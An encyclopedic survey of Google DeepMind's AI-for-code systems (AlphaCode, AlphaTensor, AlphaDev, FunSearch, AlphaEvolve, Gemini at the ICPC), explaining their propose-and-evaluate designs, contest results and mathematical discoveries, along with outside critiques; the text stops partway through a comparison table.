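# Google DeepMind's blog posts on AI for code and algorithm discovery, from AlphaCode to AlphaEvolve

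## The posts and the methods they describe

Google DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory owned by Google. The laboratory says DeepMind started in 2010. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, with Demis Hassabis as chief executive. The laboratory uses its blog to announce research, new models and partnerships. Since February 2022, a series of posts has described AI systems that write or improve computer programs. Some solve contest problems, others search for new algorithms (step-by-step procedures for a calculation), and several have produced code that Google or other companies now run. Google DeepMind advertises the blog's feed as a source of "our latest breakthroughs in cutting-edge AI research", so readers should expect promotion along with the science.

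The people who built a system usually sign its post. In *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) thank five staff members for help with text and figures. In *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) thank eleven people for the same help, including four of those five. *FunSearch*, by Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), and *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, by Lin and Cheng (2025), also have named authors, while DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) have team bylines. For AlphaCode 2, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) instead included a few paragraphs in *Introducing Gemini*, the launch post for the Gemini family of AI models on Google's main company blog, and linked to a technical report of the same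 date.

| Date of post | System | Type of task | Technical account | Released to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2022 | AlphaCode | Programs for contest problems | Preprint, February 2022; *Science*, 8 December 2022 | Problem set with tests, on the code-sharing site GitHub; the system's solutions, online |
| 5 October 2022 | AlphaTensor | Procedures for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) | *Nature*, same day | GitHub repository |
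| 7 June 2023 | AlphaDev | Short routines for sorting and for hashing (turning data into codes for quick lookup) | *Nature*, same day | The routines, in the open-source libraries LLVM libc++ and Abseil |
| 6 December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Programs for contest problems | Technical report, same day | The report and a demonstration on one problem |
| 14 December 2023 | FunSearch | Programs that build mathematical objects or pack items into bins | *Nature*, same day | Free copy of the paper; a sample of the discovered code |
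| 14 May 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Algorithms for mathematics, chips and data centres | White paper (Google's own technical document) | The white paper; early access planned for selected academics |
| 17 September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, advanced version | Programs for contest problems | None | The solutions it submitted |
| 7 May 2026 | AlphaEvolve, one year on | Uses in science, business and Google's own systems | None for the post as a whole | Public gallery of problems |
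| 23 November 2026 | Teams of Gemini 4 agents | Programs for quantum computers | Preprint, 6 November 2026 | Formal library, problem specifications and verified solutions, on GitHub |

*Science* or *Nature* published papers on four of the five systems announced before the end of 2023. For the later work, Google has issued a white paper, a preprint, or nothing beyond the post. The order of post and preprint also varied. Li and colleagues (2022) submitted the preprint of *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* six days after the first AlphaCode post, and DeepMind revised the post that December, when *Science* published the paper. The FunSearch post also gained a section a year after it first appeared. The latest announcement, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* by Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), appeared about two weeks after the preprint.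 らぼまる's *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026), on a Japanese news site, quotes their statement that the library and verified solutions are open source.

Access to AlphaEvolve widened more slowly. In December 2025, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview on Google Cloud, Google's computing-rental business. In July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its release to all Google Cloud customers, who can now run the system on problems they choose themselves.

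### The shared design

In all of these systems, one part proposes candidate solutions, typically pieces of code. Another part, the evaluator, is a program that runs the candidates and scores them. The scores determine which candidates are kept, or guide the next proposals.

A small example is a program that must put three numbers in ascending order using only one kind of step, which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if the earlier one is larger. Three different numbers can arrive in six orders, so the evaluator tries all six. The first candidate compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. It sorts four of the orders correctly but turns both 2 3 1 and 3 2 1 into 2 1 3. A second candidate fixes both failures by comparing positions 1 and 2 again at the end. A third candidate, with a needless fourth comparison, also sorts all six orders, but an evaluator that counts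 steps as well ranks it below the second.

AlphaDev's smallest task was similar to this one, but its candidate programs consisted of assembly instructions, the basic commands that a processor carries out. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) ran each unfinished program on test sequences, compared its output with the correctly sorted sequences, and rewarded correctness and speed.

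Because an evaluator checks each proposal, the method can work even when most proposals are wrong. This is a large part of its appeal for language models, which often produce plausible code that does not work. Fawzi and Romera Paredes describe FunSearch's evaluator as a guard against such "hallucinations". The drawback is the computation needed to generate and run all the failed programs.

### Where the candidates come from

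AlphaCode's candidates come from a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, which can also write computer code. The system uses sampling, which means having the model produce many different attempts at the same problem. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes drawing up to a million attempts per problem, randomly varying the model's settings and the hints it receives so that the attempts differ. The evaluator runs each attempt on the example tests printed with the problem, and about 95 percent fail. The system groups the rest by how they behave on new inputs, picks one from each of the ten largest groups with the help of a second model, and submits those. For the sorting example, the model would write thousands of complete programs from a sentence describing the job. The system uses the scores only to choose among finished attempts, not to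 generate better ones for the same problem.

AlphaTensor and AlphaDev work differently because both are built on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for playing chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero combines look-ahead search with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its own attempts. At each position, a neural network estimates which moves are promising and how well the game is likely to end. The search uses those estimates to explore continuations, and training then adjusts the network's initial estimates to favour the moves that the search explored most. Over many games the estimates improve, and the search wastes less effort.

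To apply this to algorithms, researchers have to turn the task into a one-player game. In AlphaDev's game, each move adds one instruction to the program. The position consists of the program so far and the state of the processor's memory after running it on the test inputs. If the moves were the compare-and-swap steps above, the program might sort two of the six orders after the first move, four after the second, and all six after the third.

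*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) represents the multiplication task as a three-dimensional array of numbers, which serves as AlphaTensor's game board. Each move subtracts a simple pattern that corresponds to one multiplication, and loses the player one point. The aim is to bring every entry to zero in as few moves as possible. The player was given no existing multiplication algorithms at the start, but it trained partly on artificial puzzles, which the researchers made by adding random patterns together so that they knew the answers in advance.

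FunSearch and AlphaEvolve return to language models but put them inside an evolutionary search, which keeps the best-scoring programs and generates variations on them over many rounds. A FunSearch user writes the evaluator and a seed program. In each round, the system shows the language model some programs from a stored pool, prompts it for a better one, runs the result, and adds the best results to the pool. Given the two-comparison sorter, which handles four of the six orders, the model might return the three-comparison version, which later rounds would build on. FunSearch uses Google's PaLM 2, which was already trained, and Fawzi and Romera Paredes write that other models trained on code would also work. The results of a run accumulate in the pool, which the system deliberately keeps varied because a pool of near-copies tends to stagnate.

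AlphaEvolve extends this from single functions to entire codebases. It uses two Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for fewer, better suggestions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on the system, describes the loop in biological terms, with the language model supplying mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. It also lists similar open-source systems that followed AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic applied an evolutionary loop with an independent evaluator to quantum computing in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (2026). The design therefore does not depend on Google's code or models.

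The 2025 Gemini system combines these approaches. Lin and Cheng write that the team used reinforcement learning to train it on very hard coding problems. During the contest, several Gemini agents proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and revised their work based on all the attempts.

### What a machine can score

All of these methods need an evaluator that takes little compute to run and is hard to fool. Google DeepMind therefore describes AlphaEvolve as suited to any problem whose solution can be "described as an algorithm, and automatically verified". Sorting easily meets this condition, but deciding whether a program is pleasant to use meets it only if someone first finds a measurable substitute for pleasantness. The search will then optimize for that substitute.

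Writing the evaluator can be the hard part of using AlphaEvolve, because some of the work moves from finding an algorithm to stating exactly what counts as a good one. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius ask customers only for a seed program and a script that compiles, tests and scores the candidates. But in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would steer the system to valid solutions.

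How much can be concluded from a score also varies. When AlphaTensor's game reduces the array to zero, the subtracted patterns add up exactly to the original array, which proves that the algorithm gives the right product for any matrices of the given size. The number of moves is then the exact number of multiplications the algorithm uses.

Passing tests shows that a program works on the inputs tried. In the sorting example, the six tests do amount to a proof, but only because compare-and-swap steps respond only to the order of the numbers. Without that restriction, a program that always prints 1 2 3 would pass all six. For most real tasks, passing the tests does not prove that a program is correct. When Mankowitz and colleagues used AlphaDev on a routine for unpacking data in a format Google uses, they checked correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common cases. This is good evidence, but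 the routine could still fail on uncommon ones. Contest programs that pass the printed examples face further tests from the organisers' judging system. Lin and Cheng state that the contest's organisers accepted Gemini's solutions but did not validate the system that produced them.

Testing a quantum program can be impossible, because ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted cases. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes agents that therefore write each program together with a proof of its correctness and resource requirements. They write in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. The check shows whether the program meets its written specification, but people still have to judge whether the specification describes what they wanted.

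A program's speed depends on the machine and the inputs. Instruction count is a fair substitute for measured speed when a program has no branches, but it is unreliable when the program branches. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore timed branching candidates on real processors, using 10,000 random inputs for each timing. Because outside disturbances mostly slow a program down, they used a figure near the fast end of the measurements. They repeated the final comparisons across 100 machines. Fawzi and colleagues also built a version of AlphaTensor whose reward included running time on a chosen chip, and the resulting algorithms were tailored to that chip.

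A program that is faster than the previous best may still not be the fastest possible. Mankowitz and colleagues had to enumerate roughly 10³² programs by brute force to show that, within the instruction set they allowed, no program for sorting three elements could be shorter than 17 instructions. This took more than three days even with shortcuts, and doing the same for four elements was infeasible.

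## Programming contests: AlphaCode, AlphaCode 2 and Gemini

In a programming contest, entrants have a few hours to write programs that solve written problems. An automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests and accepts it only if it gets every answer right within time and memory limits. DeepMind used Codeforces, a site whose regular contests attract tens of thousands of people, to evaluate its first two contest systems. Such contests give an AI laboratory a ready-made evaluator and many human results for comparison.

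In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reduced one of the problems that AlphaCode solved, a story about singers, to a set of equations. With four unknowns, the first equation is x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄ = b₁ and the second is 4x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ + 3x₄ = b₂. The coefficients shift one place to the right with each equation. Given the b values, the program must find positive whole numbers for the x values, or print "NO" if there are none.

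AlphaCode's program ran in time proportional to the number of unknowns. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method, takes time proportional to the cube of that number, so the program needed a shortcut. One shortcut starts by adding all four equations, which gives 10S, where S is the sum of the unknowns. Subtracting the second equation from the first then gives b₁ − b₂ = S − 4x₁, which yields x₁, and the other neighbouring pairs of equations yield the other unknowns. The program also has to read the input, wrap around from the last equation to the first, and reject answers that aren't positive whole numbers.

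### From a million programs to ten

For a problem like the singers one, AlphaCode 2, the 2023 system, generates up to a million C++ programs. Several versions of Gemini Pro, one of Google's language models, each write an equal share. Google DeepMind trained these versions further on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human solutions, with different training settings for each, and then briefly on a second, higher-quality set. The team used several versions to make the programs more varied, so that at least one was more likely to contain the right idea.

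Programs that misread the story fail on the printed example, and on average about 50,000 programs survive this filter.

Many of the surviving programs are still wrong, because an example tests very little. One program might solve the equations but fail to reject negative answers. Another model generates new inputs to separate such programs. The system has no correct outputs for these inputs, but it can compare the programs with each other. On an input with no valid solution, some programs print "NO" and others print a negative number, so the system puts them in different groups. Taking one program from each of the ten largest groups avoids using all ten submissions on copies of one mistake, though a correct program in a smaller group is never submitted.

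A second Gemini Pro model, trained to evaluate programs, scores each remaining candidate from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be correct. The system then submits the highest-scoring candidate from each group, one at a time, until the judge accepts one or all ten have failed.

The original AlphaCode also sampled up to a million programs, filtered them and grouped those that remained. DeepMind trained the system's language model on public GitHub code and then on a smaller set of contest problems. AlphaCode wrote programs in both Python and C++. It had no scoring model, so it picked a program at random from each large group.

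For both systems, the share of problems solved rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. But AlphaCode 2 needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's results with a million. That improvement must have come mostly from the models that write the programs. Better selection can explain little of it, because if 95 percent of 100 programs fail the example tests, about five remain, and the system can submit them all. Even so, Google DeepMind called AlphaCode 2 too costly to run at scale.

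### Comparisons with human contestants

DeepMind tested AlphaCode by simulating its entry in 10 Codeforces contests, all more recent than its training data. Its average estimated rank was within the top 54 percent, which DeepMind described as roughly the level of the median competitor and "far from winning competitions". Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, had been sceptical because even simple contest problems often require entrants to invent an algorithm. In a comment for the post, he compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor". The post's other endorsement came from Petr Mitrichev, a leading competitive programmer who worked at Google. Lin and Cheng later thanked him for advice on Gemini's contest entry.

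Google DeepMind tested AlphaCode 2 on 77 problems from 12 contests, each with more than 8,000 participants. The system solved 43 percent of them, compared with 25 percent for AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that this put it at the 85th percentile, and above 99.5 percent of entrants in its two best contests. Codeforces penalises slow answers, so these rankings depend partly on the team's assumption that the system would work through the problems from easiest to hardest and finish the last one after two hours. When people also specified extra properties that a correct program must have, the combined result passed the 90th percentile.

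The engineer Horace He independently checked these results. AlphaCode 2 had submitted its programs through ordinary Codeforces accounts, whose names typically combined an adjective and an animal. He found the accounts, identified a full evaluation run and counted the wrong submissions before each success. He then looked up how human entrants with the same scores had performed. Over 11 of the 12 contests, he found that AlphaCode 2 had solved 43 percent of the problems and earned a rating of about 1630, some 400 points above the original AlphaCode. Codeforces rates contestants and problems on a single scale, similar to chess ratings. The other runs had solved only two problems that this one missed, so there was little sign that Google DeepMind had picked a lucky run.

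The reconstruction therefore supports the headline figures, but it also shows how much the percentile depends on who else entered the contests. Eleven of the 12 contests were in Codeforces' easier second division, where many entrants are casual participants practising for job interviews. The organisers had declared one of the contests unrated halfway through, which probably drove some entrants away. AlphaCode 2 also benefited from its speed. In one contest it performed at a rating of 2196, while people who solved the same problems more slowly had performance ratings as low as 1640. Horace He also questioned why the team had skipped some contests and used none later than June for tests in October and November, and he asked for a live evaluation.

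AlphaCode 2's most surprising success was the problem Google DeepMind used in its public demonstration. Codeforces rates it 3200, while the next hardest problem AlphaCode 2 solved is rated 2200. Horace He suspected that the problem or its solution had leaked into the training data. Rémi Leblond, who led the project, replied that the team had searched the data for the problem, its solutions and its tutorial, and found none of them. The contest also took place after the cutoff for the contest data. According to Leblond, the models rarely produced a correct program for this problem, with a success rate several orders of magnitude lower than on problems they had trained on.

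That last point is good evidence against a leak, because a model that had memorised the solution should reproduce it often. But Leblond could not describe the general training data in any detail, so outsiders had to trust the checks.

### The limits of sampling

When AlphaCode appeared in 2022, Aaronson called it "absolutely astounding". He knew that it discarded nearly all the programs it generated and solved only about a third of the problems. But compared with the AI of his student days, he wrote, it was as if a dog had begun holding conversations in English and people were complaining about its grammar.

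Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was also impressed, but his *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022) raised two objections to the method. One was that the system depended completely on the sample inputs and outputs. Davis expected that without them, human contestants would mostly manage with a little more work, but AlphaCode's success rate would fall by a factor of about 100. AlphaCode 2 had the same weakness. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it relied heavily on filtering out bad programs. Horace He found a fairly easy problem, rated 1200, that none of its runs had solved despite many attempts, and he expected the system to do much worse wherever the printed examples were uninformative.

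The other objection was that longer programs might require too many samples. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve about a third of problems whose solutions were about 20 lines long. Davis reasoned that the number might grow exponentially with the length of the program. A 200-line program, being ten times as long, might then need a million to the tenth power, or 10⁶⁰, samples, more than any computer could generate. Davis added that only an experiment could show whether this was so.

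A colleague's similar observation led Aaronson to compare AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction. Such a machine can do something remarkable in a short calculation, but each extra step makes a correct result less likely, so longer calculations soon need an impossible number of repetitions.

AlphaCode 2 reduced the estimated number of samples, but the estimate still grows exponentially with program length. If 100 samples are enough for 20 lines, the same reasoning gives 10²⁰ samples for 200 lines. This assumes that a system must get the whole program right in one attempt. If it could instead write the program in ten parts and test each part before going on, then at a million attempts per part it would need ten million attempts in all. Real programs rarely divide so neatly, but the calculation shows how much a system gains if it can find and repair mistakes. Neither version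 of AlphaCode revised its programs. Later systems did, and they solved much harder contest problems despite the exponential growth Davis described.

### Gemini at the 2025 world finals

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer. At the world finals in Baku, Azerbaijan, in September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the top four won gold medals. An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think worked on the same problems online, under the organisers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the teams. Because the test was live and the problems were new, it raised few of the questions about old contests and leaked solutions that had followed AlphaCode 2.

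Lin and Cheng report that Gemini's agents, which could test and revise their programs, solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Gemini's total time was 677 minutes, which exceeds the contest's five hours because the ICPC adds up the times at which a team solved each problem, plus penalties for wrong submissions. The standings on CPHOF, a site that records contest results, confirm that Gemini's result would have earned second place. St Petersburg State University won with 11 problems, and the University of Tokyo came second with 10 in a total of 1,116 minutes.

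Gemini solved Problem C in the first half hour, and no university team solved it. The problem describes a network of ducts that carry liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many possible settings. The task is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. The slowest reservoir determines the time, so the program must make the smallest flow as large as it can.

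Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a weight, which Lin and Cheng call a priority value, and looks for the setting with the largest weighted total flow. For fixed weights, this is much easier than maximizing the smallest flow. A standard technique called dynamic programming can do it by building up the answer from smaller parts of the network. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, implies that the best possible smallest flow equals the lowest value that the largest weighted total can take as the weights vary.

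A small example shows why this helps. Suppose a source can send 2 litres a minute to reservoir A, 1 litre a minute to reservoir B, or divide its time between them. If it spends a fraction x of its time on A, the flows are 2x and 1 − x. The smaller flow is largest when they are equal, at x = 1/3, and each reservoir then receives 2/3 of a litre a minute. If we instead give A the weight w and B the weight 1 − w, the largest weighted total is either 2w, with everything going to A, or 1 − w, with everything going to B. The larger of these is lowest at w = 1/3, where it is also 2/3, so the second calculation gives the same value without our having to consider a divided flow.

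More reservoirs mean more weights to choose, but the quantity to minimise is still bowl-shaped, with no low points other than the minimum. Gemini's program could therefore use ternary search, which compares the values at two points within a range and discards the third of the range that cannot contain the minimum. The program nests one such search inside another to handle several weights.

OpenAI did better on the same problems. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, who said that OpenAI's models had solved all 12. Eleven answers were right on the first submission, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. OpenAI used GPT-5 and an experimental model, and did not train either specifically for the ICPC. The models could run their code but had no internet access. According to The Decoder (2025), an official ICPC judge assessed OpenAI's submissions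 alongside those of the teams.

TechSpot noted that neither company was an official entrant. The organisers checked only Gemini's solutions, not the system behind them. Lin and Cheng do not disclose how many agents ran, on what hardware or at what cost. The result therefore shows what Gemini could solve in five hours, but not how efficient it was compared with three students at one computer or with AlphaCode 2 and its million samples.

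### Later contests

AI systems have since moved from gold-medal scores to beating every human entrant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) traces OpenAI's results over two years, including those at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes an Nvidia system that worked on the 2026 IOI problems during the contest.

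| Contest | AI system | AI result | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | OpenAI | Just short of a bronze medal | 49th percentile |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic division | OpenAI | Second place | One human finalist ahead |
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | Gold-medal level | Five of 330 contestants ahead |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Gemini | 10 of 12 problems | One team ahead |
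| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, heuristic division | OpenAI | First place | All human finalists behind |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm division | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | Best human scored 4,300 |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 points | Best human scored 498.27 |

AtCoder's finals, held in Japan, bring together some of the world's best competitive programmers. In the heuristic division, entrants compete for the best score on an open-ended task with no exact answer. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the organisers chose a task meant to favour people for the 2026 contest. Przemysław Dębiak, who had narrowly beaten OpenAI's model the year before, guessed that the human finalists would have needed at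 least a few more days to match the model's 2026 score.

Despite its final score, the AI struggled in the algorithm division. Two hours in, it had failed several times on two of the five problems. It solved one after about three hours and the other later in the seven-hour contest. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company's system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event, though the human finalists faced the same problems.

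Nvidia's system had the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the IOI contestants. Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) confirms the best human score, which Xu Qiwen of China achieved.

The official ICPC site now lists the next finals, the "2026" edition, for 4–9 April 2027. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* had given the dates as 15–20 November 2026.

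### From contests to general intelligence

Lin and Cheng describe Gemini's result as a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Quoc Le, a Google DeepMind vice-president who advised the project, called it a historic moment on the way to AGI, according to the Taiwanese news site cnyes, where 王 summarised a *Financial Times* report.

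Outside scientists were impressed, but not all drew such a broad conclusion. Jelani Nelson, head of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley, would not have believed a few years earlier that AI could do this without human help. Bartek Klin, a computer scientist at Oxford, doubted that success in a timed contest would carry over to software development, where the hardest problems can take half a year of thought.

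Success in programming contests may indicate broader ability, because contests require a system to understand a complicated problem, plan several steps and carry them out without error. Lin and Cheng write that designing drugs and microchips takes the same skills. Gemini had also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad two months earlier, so its ability was not confined to code. OpenAI's result is stronger evidence of generality because its models had no special training for the ICPC.

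Nvidia's work shows that a much more specialised approach can also reach a gold-medal score. Ginsburg reports that a fairly small language model, with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), at first scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI problems. Training on 22,000 selected contest problems raised the score to 291. Repeatedly generating, testing and refining solutions raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3. A high contest score can come from specialised training and many attempts, so it does not by itself show that a system reasons well in other fields.

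Contests also leave out part of the work, because someone has already chosen the problem, made sure it has a solution, and described exactly what a correct program must do. When a software developer commented on Aaronson's post that the usual difficulty is finding out what the customer wants, Aaronson agreed and thought this would probably be harder for AI. Drug designers may not even know whether a suitable molecule exists, and they can't check automatically within seconds whether they have found one.

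## New algorithms in mathematics: AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind also used this method of automatically proposing and scoring solutions on mathematical problems whose best answer nobody knew. It began in 2022 with matrix multiplication, a basic step in computer graphics, weather forecasting and neural networks.

### Why one multiplication matters

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A times B, pairs each row of A with each column of B. The bottom-left entry of the result, for example, is a₂₁b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₁, where a₂₁ is the number in row 2, column 1 of A. Each of the four entries takes two multiplications, so the method uses eight in all.

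In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven multiplications. Two of his seven products are (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ and a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁). Adding them gives the bottom-left entry, because the two a₂₂b₁₁ terms cancel. This saves no multiplications by itself, but the method reuses the first product in the bottom-right entry and the second in the top-left one.

The method takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it isn't worth using on 2×2 matrices of single numbers. But the entries can themselves be matrices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* gives the example of a matrix with 20,000 rows and columns, which can be treated as a 2×2 grid of blocks with 10,000 rows and columns each. Adding two such blocks takes 100 million additions, while multiplying them by the school method takes a trillion multiplications,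 so the extra additions add little work. Strassen's method can then be used again to multiply the blocks. For two 1,024×1,024 matrices, ten rounds of halving reduce the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

Shmuel Winograd soon proved that seven multiplications is the minimum for 2×2 matrices. Nobody knows the minimum for 3×3. Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, report that the best known method uses 23 multiplications and that the best proven lower limit is 19.

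### AlphaTensor's game

In the game that Fawzi and colleagues designed, the board for multiplying two 2×2 matrices, A and B, is a 4×4×4 array, or tensor. Each cell stands for one entry of A, one entry of B and one entry of the result. It starts at 1 if the product of the first two is a term in the third, and at 0 otherwise, so eight cells hold a 1. In each move, the player chooses a combination of A's entries, a combination of B's entries, and the entries of the result that will use their product. These choices determine the pattern to subtract from the board. The school method removes a single 1 with each move, so it clears the board in eight moves.

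Strassen's method finishes in seven moves, but some of them seem to make things worse. His product (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁ is added to the bottom-left entry and subtracted from the bottom-right one. Playing it first clears one cell but puts unwanted numbers in three empty ones, which later moves must cancel. A player that tried to clear as many cells as possible each turn would avoid it. One of the larger versions of the game also has more than 10³³ possible moves per turn. AlphaZero's look-ahead search suits such a game because it can take into account what a move makes possible later.

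After training, AlphaTensor rediscovered Strassen's method within minutes. It also found new methods for each matrix size, thousands of them for some sizes. Most equalled existing records, and a few beat them. Multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 one takes 100 multiplications with the school method, 80 with the best earlier human method, and 76 with AlphaTensor's. Its methods tailored to particular chips multiplied large matrices 10 to 20 percent faster than the usual ones on the same hardware.

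The most surprising result was for 4×4 matrices. Using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, and AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47. The new method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. An unwanted term that appears twice therefore cancels out, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it would remain and make the answer wrong.

Specialists disagreed about the importance of AlphaTensor's results. Josh Alman of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that the work was "a very neat result" and a proof of concept for a possible breakthrough. Virginia Vassilevska Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it "a little overhyped" and regarded AlphaTensor as another tool.

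### How conventional search caught up

AlphaTensor also reduced the record for 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Three days after the *Nature* paper, Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer of Johannes Kepler University Linz announced a method with 95. Their program started from AlphaTensor's method and took only a few seconds. In a week of computation from scratch, it also found a different 47-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices. They had never searched that size before AlphaTensor's result, because they believed that Strassen's 49 was unbeatable.

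Their technique uses no neural network. Kauers and Moosbauer start from any correct method and look for two products that share a factor. Suppose the method adds PQ to result X and PR to result Y. It can instead add P(Q + R) to X, then subtract PR from X and add it to Y. This "flip" changes one of the products but not the results or the number of multiplications. After many flips, two products may have both factors in common, and the program can merge them into one. The "flip graph" is the network of methods connected by these changes.

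Later flip-graph searches reduced the 5×5 record to 93 multiplications, which AlphaEvolve matched but did not beat in 2025. A 5×5 method would need 91 or fewer to beat Strassen's on very large matrices. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (Medley, Gokul and colleagues, 2026) notes that flip-graph searches now hold the modulo-2 records for 5×5, 6×6 and 7×7. The paper's own program, which takes over a billion steps per second on a graphics chip, cut the 7×7 record from 248 to 245. The 4×4 record modulo 2 is still 47.

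Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, writes that DeepMind conceded AlphaTensor was a dead end after failing to extend it beyond matrix multiplication.

### FunSearch and cap sets

FunSearch was easier to move between problems because its candidates were ordinary Python functions. Its main test was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest cap set in a grid where each coordinate can be 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. Lines can wrap around the edges of the grid, so three different points are in a line exactly when their coordinates in every position add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions, and in eight dimensions there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities to consider.

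For the *Nature* paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), the researchers wrote a fixed program that builds a set one point at a time, always adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch had to find only the function that assigns the priorities.

If that function gives every point the same priority and the program takes them in numerical order, it selects exactly the points made of 0s and 1s, because any point containing a 2 lies on a line with two of those points, both of which come earlier. In eight dimensions this gives 2⁸ = 256 points, and finding a larger set requires a better priority function.

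Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, the weaker one first, followed by the header of a third for the language model to write. To keep the pool of programs varied, FunSearch divides it into groups, called islands, that evolve independently. From time to time, it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving island. The published results took about a million samples.

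In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, larger than any known before. The code it wrote treated points differently if the same number appeared at mirrored positions, and the researchers used this to work out an explicit construction by hand.

The paper's other cap set result concerns how fast the largest cap set grows as the number of dimensions n increases. Its size is roughly Cⁿ, and mathematicians want to know C. The 512-point set shows only that C is at least the eighth root of 512, about 2.18, which is below the existing lower bound of 2.2180. FunSearch therefore searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. Its first discovery raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program, noticed a symmetry, and restricted the search to sets with that symmetry. This produced most of the gain, raising the bound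 to 2.2202. The total improvement was the largest in 20 years, but the best upper bound is 2.756, so C remains very uncertain.

Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who collaborated on the project, told Fawzi and Romera Paredes that he learned something from studying the programs. He later applied FunSearch to two more classes of problems. According to Davis, Ellenberg said building a version mathematicians could use had taken serious work.

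FunSearch's practical example was online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and a program must choose a bin for each without knowing what comes next. A common heuristic, best fit, puts each item in the bin with the least space that still fits it. Fawzi and Romera Paredes report that FunSearch's rules used fewer bins than such heuristics. The search tailored each rule to a particular kind of data, so the same rule may not win on other data. In a 2024 update, they also describe using FunSearch in contests that reward the best approximate answer. Human programmers wrote most of each solution, FunSearch evolved the function that guided it, and the results beat those of top competitors.

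### What AlphaEvolve adds

Google DeepMind compares AlphaEvolve with FunSearch in the white paper.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to test a candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many AI chips in parallel |
| Samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small; larger ones did not help | Better models give better results |
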